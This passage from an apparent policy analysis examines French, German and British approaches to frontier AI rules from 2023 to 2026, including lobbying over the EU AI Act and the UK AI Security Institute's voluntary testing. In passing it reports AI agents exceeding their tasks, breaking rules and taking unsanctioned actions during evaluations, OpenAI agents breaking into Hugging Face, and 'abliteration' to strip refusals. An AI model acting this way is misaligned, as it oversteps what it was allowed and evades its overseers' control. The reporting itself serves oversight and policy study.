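Large companies supported this position as well. In a letter to the negotiators, the main German and French business associations, BDI and MEDEF, opposed separate tiers for foundation models, according to Table.Media's *AI Act: Industry calls for new approach to foundation models* (2023). As users of AI, German manufacturers had reasons to prefer duties on developers. But SAP and Bosch had also invested in a developer, Aleph Alpha (Fortune, 2023), and they may also have worried that duties on models would delay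 the products they wanted.

By contrast, creative industries wanted legal duties for foundation models. Table.Media's *AI Act: Data protection authorities call for regulation of basic models* (2023) reported that Germany's data protection authorities wanted them too. The German government therefore chose between domestic groups with different demands.

Cédric O was the most controversial link between a developer and a government. He was France's digital minister until May 2022 and advised Mistral on public affairs from its founding until February 2024. France's ethics authority, the HATVP, had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues or owning shares in technology companies. The ban lasted three years, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. Corporate Europe Observatory cited reports that his Mistral shares had earned him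 €23 million.

In the Senate, the centrist Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing the government's position to weaken the act, PYMNTS reported. Jean-Noël Barrot, then digital minister, denied the allegations and pointed to the HATVP's role in preventing conflicts of interest. The HATVP later confirmed that it had opened a file on O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Opening a file does not establish that he broke the rules.

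O's critics also point to an apparent change of mind. As a minister in 2022, he said "we need more regulation", even if the EU ended up with different rules from the United States. He then helped start the June 2023 open letter in which European executives called for lighter rules. In 2026 he told the parliamentary inquiry under oath that his views had not changed "one iota". He said he supported strict rules for risky uses and objected only to regulating a technology because of its power.

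France's record during his time in office partly supports him. The duties it proposed in 2022 applied to general-purpose AI that could be used in high-risk systems, so they still depended on use. His account of the dates is less convincing. He told the inquiry that the provisions he opposed appeared in September 2023, but the Parliament had adopted duties for all foundation models in June, the same month as the open letter.

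Similar wording is not enough to trace the French position directly to Mistral. On 16 November, Willison (2023) quoted Mensch's argument that regulating a foundation model made no more sense than regulating the C programming language because people can write malware with it. The next day Macron said that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). But the Commission had organised its first draft around uses two years before Mistral existed, and the French government had already objected to model duties by 9 November.

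There is strong evidence that the companies had access to their governments and that the governments repeated the companies' arguments. It is harder to show that either government would have supported duties on AI models without the lobbying. The companies probably did more to turn a general concern about competitiveness into a specific objection than to create the concern.

### What Mistral's Microsoft deal proves

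In late February 2024, less than a month after the member states approved the act, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. The news embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as a way to reduce Europe's dependence on American companies.

The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether Microsoft and Mistral had been planning their deal during the negotiations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, he reported that many people involved in the act saw Microsoft, Google and other large American companies lobby less towards the end of the negotiations, after Mistral had done the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft.

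These suspicions are reasonable, but the deal does not prove them. Companies rarely agree on a partnership in a few days, so Mistral and Microsoft had probably begun talking before the announcement. That does not show they were talking in November 2023, or that Microsoft influenced what Mistral told ministers. Both companies had an interest in lighter rules and could have argued for them separately. Emails, contract drafts or records of joint lobbying would be much better evidence.

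The €15 million was also a small amount, less than 1% of Mistral's valuation of about €2 billion in its December 2023 funding round. In May 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. That decision was about control of the company, not lobbying, but it makes it less likely that Microsoft could give Mistral orders.

The deal is better evidence against the claim that a French model would by itself make Europe independent. Mistral still needed American computing power and a way to reach customers. A government that knew this could still prefer a French company using Microsoft's servers to an American company that supplied both the servers and the model, but it would gain less independence than ministers had suggested.

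### Fear of dependence before the lobbying campaign

Well before the dispute over the act, officials at the German economics ministry (BMWK) warned that Germany and Europe could become increasingly dependent on American AI models. The warning appears in *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen*, an April 2023 briefing that prepared a state secretary for a meeting with companies about large AI models.

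They gave several reasons. German companies would have to share sensitive data with foreign suppliers, might find it hard to switch and would lose part of the profits. Germany would also have less influence over the models' quality, languages and fit with European rules. One suggested talking point was the concern that German companies would become mere users of products from large American companies, "which then set the rules".

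The figures in the briefing came partly from a ministry-funded feasibility study by the German AI Association, an industry group. The study found that 73% of large AI models since 2017 had come from the United States and 15% from China. The briefing also compared $47 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2022 with $2 billion in Germany. Aleph Alpha had raised only €28 million at the time.

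The briefing is good evidence that fear of dependence was more than an excuse officials invented in November. But industry had already helped shape it, since the association supplied the study and was due to open the meeting. The officials also had a bureaucratic interest in AI. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, another internal memo from the same month recommended making the ministry "visible" in the field because of the media coverage.

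The officials did not propose weaker rules for models. They wanted German boards to invest, and suggested that the state secretary avoid mentioning public money because the ministry might not have any. They also counted influence over compliance with the AI Act as an advantage of having German models.

Fear of dependence can therefore support opposite positions. A government may weaken duties on models to help a domestic developer catch up, or strengthen them to gain some control over foreign models it cannot replace. Ministers also had to believe that binding duties would hurt European developers more than American ones, as Mistral and Aleph Alpha argued, to move from the April briefing to the joint paper of November.

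### Delay, sovereignty and industrial AI

By the time the act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, Germany no longer had a leading model developer to protect. Aleph Alpha had moved away from training foundation models in September 2024 to concentrate on business software, according to its entry, *Aleph Alpha*, in the company directory Europe Alternatives. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that the company would sign the code's chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk. France still had Mistral, which signed the code.

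Business opposition to the act continued. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models and the rules for high-risk uses. The heads of Siemens and SAP called that month for a more fundamental revision of Europe's AI and data laws. The Commission refused the pause, and the duties for general-purpose models started on time.

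France and Germany then supported part of what the companies wanted. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, they called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules but not to the model duties. The next day the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. The Commission had been working on the package for months, so the two governments were supporting an existing plan.

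As the National Law Review reported, the final revision came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Rules | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
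| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | None |

The revision also made the act stricter in one respect, by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

Some developers criticized the delay, as did campaigners. O, who by then ran an AI education company, told the inquiry that he regretted the delay because AI products for children needed strict rules, even though those rules were bad for his business. Cyrielle Chatelain, who questioned him, said people she had met in Brussels expected the changes to create more legal uncertainty than they removed. A company that had already paid to comply could lose its advantage over one that had waited.

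Campaigners blamed large American companies for the revision. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU: 'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies, NGO analysis claims* (2026) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposals with the positions of large technology companies. The two groups found many similarities and argued that the Trump administration and the European far right had helped. These similarities are some evidence of influence, but European manufacturers had also publicly asked for a delay, and the comparison cannot separate their influence from that of the American companies.

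The governments also continued to disagree about sovereignty. Eligibility for SecNumCloud, France's strictest certificate for cloud services, depends partly on where a provider is based and who owns it. Germany wanted a European equivalent that would admit more providers from outside Europe. O told the inquiry that the German approach did not seem to guarantee the highest level of security. He also recalled a European minister telling him that America supplied Eastern Europe's nuclear protection, and that they could talk about digital sovereignty when France was ready to do the same. O thought attitudes were changing because of Trump.

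The joint French and German agenda is narrower than its name suggests. The two governments could agree on later deadlines and on using more European software, and at the Berlin summit they announced plans for Mistral and SAP to provide AI for public administration. But they still differed on whether a European service could depend on an American company, which would matter a great deal if the US government ordered another cut-off.

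Merz, chancellor since May 2025, wanted lighter rules for industrial AI, such as systems that control machines or inspect parts. In September 2026, he also signed the Finnish-led call for mandatory testing of frontier models. The two positions are compatible because testing OpenAI's next model costs a German machine-builder very little directly. If its own product counts as high-risk, however, the company has to manage the risks, prepare technical documents, arrange human oversight and show that the product complies before selling it.

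In 2023 France and Germany both tried to weaken the chapter on frontier models. In 2025 and 2026 their main public demand was to delay or ease the rules on high-risk uses and industrial AI. The Council's working groups do not meet in public, so the two governments may have asked for softer model rules in private. But their joint position at the Berlin summit did not include the pause on model obligations that Mistral and other companies had requested.

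Domestic institutions may have contributed to this change. Scholz's coalition had divided economic and digital policy between the Greens and the FDP. Merz created a separate ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation, which drafted Germany's law implementing the act, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Germany's Implementation Act for the EU AI Act*. A single lead ministry makes a public split less likely, but that ministry could favour either strict or light rules.

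### Does economic structure predict the difference?

France has a national model developer and Germany has a larger industrial base. Manufacturing accounts for about a fifth of Germany's economic output and about a tenth of France's. If producers' interests decide policy, as Moravcsik's account suggests, France would probably care more about duties on models and Germany about duties on products that contain AI.

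The requests of early 2024 and Merz's later demands fit this prediction. But in November 2023 France and Germany had almost the same position. That is less surprising if Germany is counted as having both a developer and many industrial users, since Aleph Alpha was still trying to compete. Aleph Alpha changed its business in 2024, which allows a rough test. If this explanation is right, Germany should then have become more willing to accept strict duties for frontier developers while still seeking relief for manufacturers.

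The earlier model of stringency, in which the government chose 5, gives an idea of the expected effect. Suppose the domestic developer leaves the frontier and its weight of 0.3 goes in equal parts to industrial users, who want 4, and the public, which wants 8. The government's choice becomes

0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 8 = 6.2.

Germany's government opposed binding duties for AI models in 2023, but three years later its chancellor called for mandatory testing. France did not sign that call, though it later launched its own declaration.

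But Germany also changed its chancellor and governing coalition between the two dates. The incidents of summer 2026 made frontier AI look more dangerous, and the June cut-off had exposed Europe's dependence on American developers. Any of these could have influenced Merz. His signature is also weaker evidence than a Council vote for mandatory testing would be.

France's position is harder to explain by Mistral's interests alone. The French government accepted the model duties in 2024 and did not publicly ask to suspend them in 2025, although Mistral had signed the companies' letter. Mistral may have needed less protection by then. It was already complying with the code, and when Mensch met the EU's competition commissioner in February 2026, he emphasised access to electricity and good data, according to Comte and Crofts (2026). France may also have seen little chance of changing model duties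 that had just come into force.

German industry did not behave quite as predicted either. The BDI opposed separate duties for the strongest models in 2023, and Mercedes-Benz joined the request to postpone model duties in 2025. Large users seem to have valued quick access and less regulation overall more than making developers pay for more tests.

Aleph Alpha may provide another test of Moravcsik's account. The company still lobbies on the act. In its July 2026 entry in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister, *praxisnahe und bürokratiearme Umsetzung der Europäischen Datenschutzgrundverordnung*, it asks for practical implementation with little bureaucracy and for protection of the interests of providers based in Germany. In April 2026 it agreed to merge with the Canadian developer Cohere, subject to regulators' approval. If the combined company trained large models in Germany, Berlin would again have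 a developer to protect, and Moravcsik's account would predict weaker German support for strict model duties.

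## The United Kingdom between a promised law and voluntary testing

France and Germany argued over how demanding a law on frontier AI should be. Britain promised such a law in 2024 but had not published a draft by the end of November 2026. It still relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute (AISI).

### From the King's Speech to the suspended technology deal

Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a session of Parliament, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on these developers, and did not announce a bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would follow within a year. It would make the voluntary testing agreements binding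 and put the Institute at arm's length from ministers. According to Computer Weekly, a draft was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024, but none appeared.

In January 2025 the government adopted an "AI Opportunities Action Plan", written by the investor Matt Clifford, which focused on data centres, public data and wider use of AI. The next month Britain refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit, partly because it wanted the statement to cover national security more fully. It signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity there.

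Three days after the refusal, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyber attacks and crime, not bias or free speech. AI minister Kanishka Narayan later told MPs and peers that the name reflected AI's growing importance for national security and probably helped with recruitment, according to the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He was not in office at the time and described his information as second-hand. The change fits Britain's explanation for its refusal in Paris. It also suited the Trump administration, which dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute four months later.

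Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing, during Trump's state visit in September 2025. It provided for AISI to work with its American counterpart and supported "pro-innovation" AI policy, but did not require Britain to abandon its promised frontier AI law. American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain around the same time, including £22 billion from Microsoft.

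The memorandum was to take effect alongside progress on a wider trade agreement, so Washington could easily suspend work on it that December over unrelated trade disputes. In February 2026 Lord Rook asked Narayan about rumours that Britain's eagerness to advance the deal was weakening its ties with other countries. Narayan called the United States a key ally but pointed to his recent meetings with Indian, Australian, French and Norwegian ministers.

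The government had signalled a consultation on AI legislation for late 2025, but that did not appear either. In May 2026 an MP asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026), he answered that existing laws already applied to AI where people used it, and that new powers would bring more chatbots under the rules on illegal content. Neither the existing laws nor the new powers would require a developer to have a frontier model tested before release.

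### What AISI can test and what it cannot require

The Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyber attacks, and tries to get around their safeguards. It also studies how models behave during a task. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the Institute's research on "cheating", in which a model goes beyond its task or breaks explicit rules. The findings suggest that more capable models could cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

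AISI can help a developer fix a problem before release, but its powers end there.

| Stage | What AISI can do if the developer agrees | What it cannot require |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test the model's capabilities and safeguards | Access, or enough time for a thorough test |
| Release decision | Report risks and suggest fixes | A change, a delay or a decision not to release |
| After release | Continue its research and share findings | Incident reports or withdrawal of the model |

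In 2024 AISI told a parliamentary committee that it would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. The committee was already worried that AISI might struggle to get models without the power to compel access, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Other British regulators do not decide on releases either. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, said in February 2026 that three regulators had told that committee they could not approve or reject a new AI product.

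The voluntary arrangement has still given Britain unusual access. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*, Narayan said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States to see almost every frontier model from the major Western developers. A minister has an interest in making that claim, but the Institute had already worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

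Developers also benefit, because they can use the Institute's expertise and point to its tests when critics ask for regulation. The government keeps its rules light and learns about new models early. Calling this an exchange is partly an inference, since no published agreement makes one side conditional on the other. Darren Jones's remark that access gave Britain a reason to stay aligned with Washington is the best direct support for that inference.

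Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the Institute in September 2026, so the Institute missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody had confirmed this, according to Minval Politika.

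The arrangement then came close to breaking down. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that both companies would hold back their new models from the Institute because the White House wanted American tests to come first. According to Tech.eu, the Institute was evaluating the latest models again by October, after work with developers and the US government.

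The exchange therefore now depends on the US government as well. Light UK rules may keep OpenAI and Anthropic cooperative, but they are a much weaker incentive for the US government to let the companies share their models.

### Would a legal duty secure access or endanger it?

Narayan told the human rights committee in February 2026 that he saw no need to put the AI Security Institute (AISI) on a statutory footing, because AISI's access to models before release was already unmatched. He promised to keep the question under review. His argument was reasonable at the time, but it depended on access that developers could withdraw.

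A legal duty would make testing less dependent on developers' goodwill. It would also treat competitors equally. Under a voluntary system, a developer that waits for a thorough test may lose customers to one that doesn't. A law that made both wait would remove that advantage.

Requiring tests by law could make them worse, however. A developer that cooperates voluntarily might give AISI a version of the model without safeguards, explain how it trained the model and let its engineers answer questions. If testing were compulsory, the developer might provide only what the law required and have its lawyers handle the questions. It could also launch the model later in Britain than elsewhere, since the British market is small.

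Whether a legal duty would work better than voluntary testing depends on which models AISI would miss under a voluntary system. As an invented example, suppose developers release ten frontier models in a year, and one accounts for half of the total risk. A voluntary test finds 80% of a model's risk, while a compulsory one finds 60%. If every developer cooperates, voluntary testing finds 80% of the total risk, and a legal duty would be worse. But if the developer of the riskiest model refuses, AISI finds only 80% of the remaining half, or 40% of the total. The duty would then be better, even though AISI still tests nine of the ten models under the voluntary system.

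Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic presented as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, may have been a model of that kind. A British law might not have applied to it, because Anthropic at first gave it only to vetted American organisations. A rule that makes testing a condition of sale does not cover a model that is not sold in Britain. To get access to such a model, Britain would have to threaten the company's other business there.

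American law could also conflict with a British duty to give models to AISI. If the Commerce Department barred a developer from exporting a model, the company could not lawfully hand it over, whatever Parliament had decided. It would probably withhold the model from British customers as well. The duty would be more useful if the White House had only asked the company informally not to share the model.

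### Policy under Burnham

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026, his team seemed ready to reconsider Britain's relationship with the American AI industry. At a hearing on 8 July, Liam Byrne, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee, cited a Financial Times report that Burnham's team was very worried about a US-centric approach and its "unfettered tech boosterism". Narayan declined to predict what would change, according to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He kept responsibility for AI under Burnham and began attending cabinet.

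In August, after the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins became public, Narayan said the government could introduce binding rules if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. Such a threat can improve voluntary arrangements, since companies may cooperate to avoid a law. But Narayan did not say what would count as failure, and he had no bill ready. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 within weeks, and the government tried to restore access through diplomacy rather than legislation.

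Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also objected to Matt Clifford taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford's move shows how closely a few people connected the government to the companies it might regulate, but it does not prove that Anthropic influenced government policy.

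In October, the government announced that it would use frontier AI to strengthen its cyber defences, building on two pilot schemes that had helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. It would work with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to plan for incidents involving AI agents. It would also consider changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, and look at how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses.

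Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI and society, pointed out that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* also quotes her concern that only the operators of essential services might have to report incidents. Under such a rule, a hospital would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but a developer that saw the same agent escape during a test might not have to.

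Her criticism of the October measures is fair, although amending a bill already before Parliament is probably the quickest way to make any reporting compulsory. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is designed to protect essential services and is much less suitable for deciding how developers should train or release models.

Narayan's language changed more than the law did. In February he had welcomed a shift in focus from abstract, long-term risks to harms that people already experience, and had described the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park as an "insular, elite conversation". In October he called frontier AI a question of national security and democratic power, and told companies not to release systems they could not control. The summer's incidents, the loss of access in June and the new prime minister could each explain the difference, but a change of AI minister could not, because Narayan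 made both speeches.

Burnham put more emphasis on international agreement than on domestic law. In his September speech to the UN General Assembly, he committed Britain to leading work on a global agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). He can pursue it through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. An agreement could cover models built abroad better than a British law would, but it needs the consent of the governments that host the developers.

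### What Parliament asked for

Pressure for legislation began before the summer's incidents. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, Lord Holmes called for the government to end its "wait-and-see" approach and introduce a bill covering every sector (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). By November, two parliamentary committees had also asked for legislation.

In a report published on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for stricter duties for riskier systems, a ban on uses incompatible with human rights, and a single regulator able to enforce the rules. The committee found that existing laws dealt mainly with the people who use AI and gave regulators no power to test systems before release, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*.

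Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chaired the committee, had introduced a bill six days earlier to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to Burnham in support, but the government said the bill was not the right approach. Stan (2026) notes in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the letter also asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

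The bill defines a superintelligent system as one capable of seriously damaging British security by neutralising or getting around the relevant human authorities. A definition based on capability avoids the problems of a compute threshold, but someone has to find out whether a model has that capability before the ban can apply. If developers can refuse to submit their models, AISI may be unable to tell. The bill tries to address this by having the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build a superintelligent system. Depending on how ministers defined precursors, the restrictions could affect a handful of training runs or much of the AI industry.

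Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, for Friday 13 November. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Such bills usually come up late in the day, and a single objection can block one that MPs have not had time to debate. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. If that is correct, MPs did not debate Sobel's bill six days earlier. Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, led the 19 November debate and wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems, but a debate of that kind cannot force the government to legislate.

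The most detailed proposal came that month from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*, identified ten gaps in British safeguards, according to SCL, a British society for technology law.

| Area | What the committee found missing |
|---|---|
| Setting limits | Definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds |
| Development and testing | Legal powers to access models; independent checks of developers' safety claims; adequate controls on training, testing and internal use; compulsory safety assessments before release |
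| Release and use | Compulsory reports of incidents and near misses; powers to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment; adequate safeguards for models that nobody can recall |
| Accountability | Adequate liability rules and routes to compensation; adequate protection for whistleblowers |

The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, AISI would provide evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. Keeping the regulator separate may help AISI remain a technical partner, although developers would know that its findings could lead to an order against them.

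The proposed regulator could pause high-risk training, which goes further than the Commission's powers under the AI Act. Britain could enforce a pause on Google DeepMind's work in London, though DeepMind might respond by moving more of its work abroad. Britain would have little control over a training run in Texas, except by restricting what the developer could later sell in Britain.

### Why did the promised bill never appear?

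American pressure is one possible explanation. In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. Together with Jones's later remark about access, this is direct evidence that some people close to the government connected the lack of a law to the United States. It does not establish that the US government asked for the delay. No American demand that Britain drop the bill has become public, so ministers may have been trying to avoid a dispute.

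The dates also limit how much American pressure can explain. The King's Speech in July 2024 left out an AI bill while Joe Biden was still president. His administration required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests, so it was unlikely to object to a modest British requirement. Britain has also resisted clearer American demands by keeping its digital services tax and its Online Safety Act, though it may have found it easier to give up a law that did not yet exist.

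There is more evidence that ministers cared about investment. In December 2025 Narayan told MPs that AI laws should "balance growth and safety", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025). At the July 2026 hearing he credited the government's AI growth zones, areas with faster permits for data centres, with attracting more than £28 billion of private money, and said he had negotiated for 100,000 advanced chips. The Guardian's sources linked investment directly to the bill, saying ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

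It is much less certain that a testing law would have driven investors away, because data-centre investors care more about electricity and permits. Ministers could still have believed that investors would take a new law as a bad sign, and that belief is enough to explain a delay, even if it was mistaken.

Lack of parliamentary time is the weakest explanation for the delay in the first two years. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons, and Parliament passed a data law in 2025 and a policing law with new powers over chatbots in 2026. The government could have sought time for a short bill on frontier models, but it gave that bill a lower priority.

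Lack of agreement on the bill's contents is a more convincing explanation for the delay. The Guardian's February report quoted a source who said there were no firm proposals. In June 2025 the newspaper reported that ministers had postponed the bill by at least another year to prepare a broader one that would also cover copyright. The broader bill tied rules for a few frontier developers to a dispute between AI companies and the creative industries that had already delayed the data law. A narrower testing bill would have avoided much of that conflict.

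No single explanation covers the whole period. The lack of a settled text probably matters most for 2024, before Trump took office. From 2025, ministers had reasons to leave the text unsettled because they wanted to stay close to Washington and attract investment. The two motives are hard to separate because many of the investors are American, and some also supply the models that AISI tests. Because frontier AI is concentrated in a few American companies, one decision in London can put investment, model access and diplomatic relations at risk together.

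Lack of time may become a better explanation for the absence of a bill from now on. The current session began in May 2026, and Mondaq does not expect the next King's Speech before late 2027. If the government waited until then and the bill took a year to pass, it would become law in late 2028, with a general election due by August 2029. Ministers do not have to wait, however, because they can introduce a bill at any point in a session.

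## What middle powers have signed together and enacted alone

Burnham's government had no frontier AI bill in autumn 2026, but it could still join other governments in asking for rules. Leaders issued two texts within seven weeks. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders launched the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. The Paris declaration followed on 9 November, after a meeting chaired by Macron. The September call goes further on testing and international oversight, while the Paris declaration is more detailed, and companies also signed it.

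### The two texts, clause by clause

The full wording of the September call is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. The Paris text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Issue | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory, as part of companies' safety protocols | Compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise |
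| Independent evaluation | Qualified evaluators get enough access to assess risks | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Publishing results | Greater transparency in general | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, in a public repository |
| Incident reporting | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Common categories and early warnings, and a possible new mechanism |
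| International institution | UN members explore creating one | No new body; a role for the existing network of AI evaluators |
| Shutting models down | Not covered | Developers build in a way to stop models they control |
| Liability and whistleblowers | Not covered | Clearer responsibility for large-scale damage, and confidential channels for employees |
| Penalties | None | None |

The word "mandatory" appears only in the September call, and its meaning there is not entirely clear. The leaders called on companies to include mandatory testing in their own safety protocols, so a company could comply without any new law by forbidding its staff to release an untested model. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the call sets no technical thresholds and creates no testing regime.

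The Paris signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. The effect of this promise depends on what those authorities already require. In France, developers have to follow the AI Act whether or not they signed. Britain has no binding standard for testing frontier models, so developers there have much less to comply with.

Neither text defines an independent evaluator or specifies who should choose and pay one. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting company, on independent evaluation three days before the September call. A consultant may do careful work, but it has a reason to keep its client happy. A public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute avoids that problem but needs the developer's permission.

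On incident reporting, the Paris declaration covers more events but commits its signatories to less. It includes "precursor signals" of serious harm, which could cover a model's failed attempt to escape a test. Schwab and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute had recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs, in an account from July 2026. Under a rule limited to actual damage, few such cases might reach another government. But the Paris signatories only recognised "the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

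The September call and the Paris declaration differ most on the UN. The September call proposes exploring an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to explore such an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The Paris declaration mentions the September call approvingly but omits the institution.

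Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is useful, but an AI agency would need to inspect roughly the opposite set of countries. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons requires countries without them to accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only voluntarily. Those five include the United States and China, where the most dangerous AI models are. An AI agency would also have to measure a model's capabilities, which is harder than measuring a quantity of uranium.

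### What the companies promised in Paris

Developers who signed the Paris declaration promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to be able to stop a model during training and internal use. Covering these stages matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which a rule that began at release would not have covered. But the promise applies only to operations "within their control", which leaves out downloaded copies of open-weight models.

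The declaration addresses open-weight models separately. The signatories acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", changing a model's parameters so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. They also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research and safety, and did not suggest restricting releases. Mistral and Hugging Face signed, and a ban on open models would have hurt them badly.

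The French presidency presented the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The claim is true only in a narrow sense, because developers had already made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the declaration cites them. The broader mix of governments, companies and researchers is newer than voluntary commitments.

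The clause on outside evaluation contains both "as appropriate" and "where appropriate", and developers are to act "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets evaluators in on its own terms could reasonably claim to comply without changing anything. The companies may have asked for this wording, but governments often ask for such wording too, and there is no way to know who wanted it without the earlier drafts. The companies did accept commitments on shutdowns and internal governance that are missing from the September call.

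### No penalties, and a treaty with different limits

Neither text sets penalties. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the commitments can be without them. A company may suffer bad publicity for breaking its promises, but only if it signed.

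Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, made a similar criticism of the September call. He warned that negotiating a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wanted the EU and the US government to enforce existing law, including laws against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions.

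He is right that the Commission does not need a UN agency to use its powers under the AI Act. His proposal helps less in countries without such a law. Prosecutors may also struggle to convict an executive of hacking if an AI agent broke into a system against the company's instructions.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. Canada and Japan, which are not members, signed in February 2025. But the treaty lets each country choose how to address risks from private companies and does not require tests of frontier models before release. It has more legal force than the 2026 texts, but its provisions for frontier developers are less demanding.

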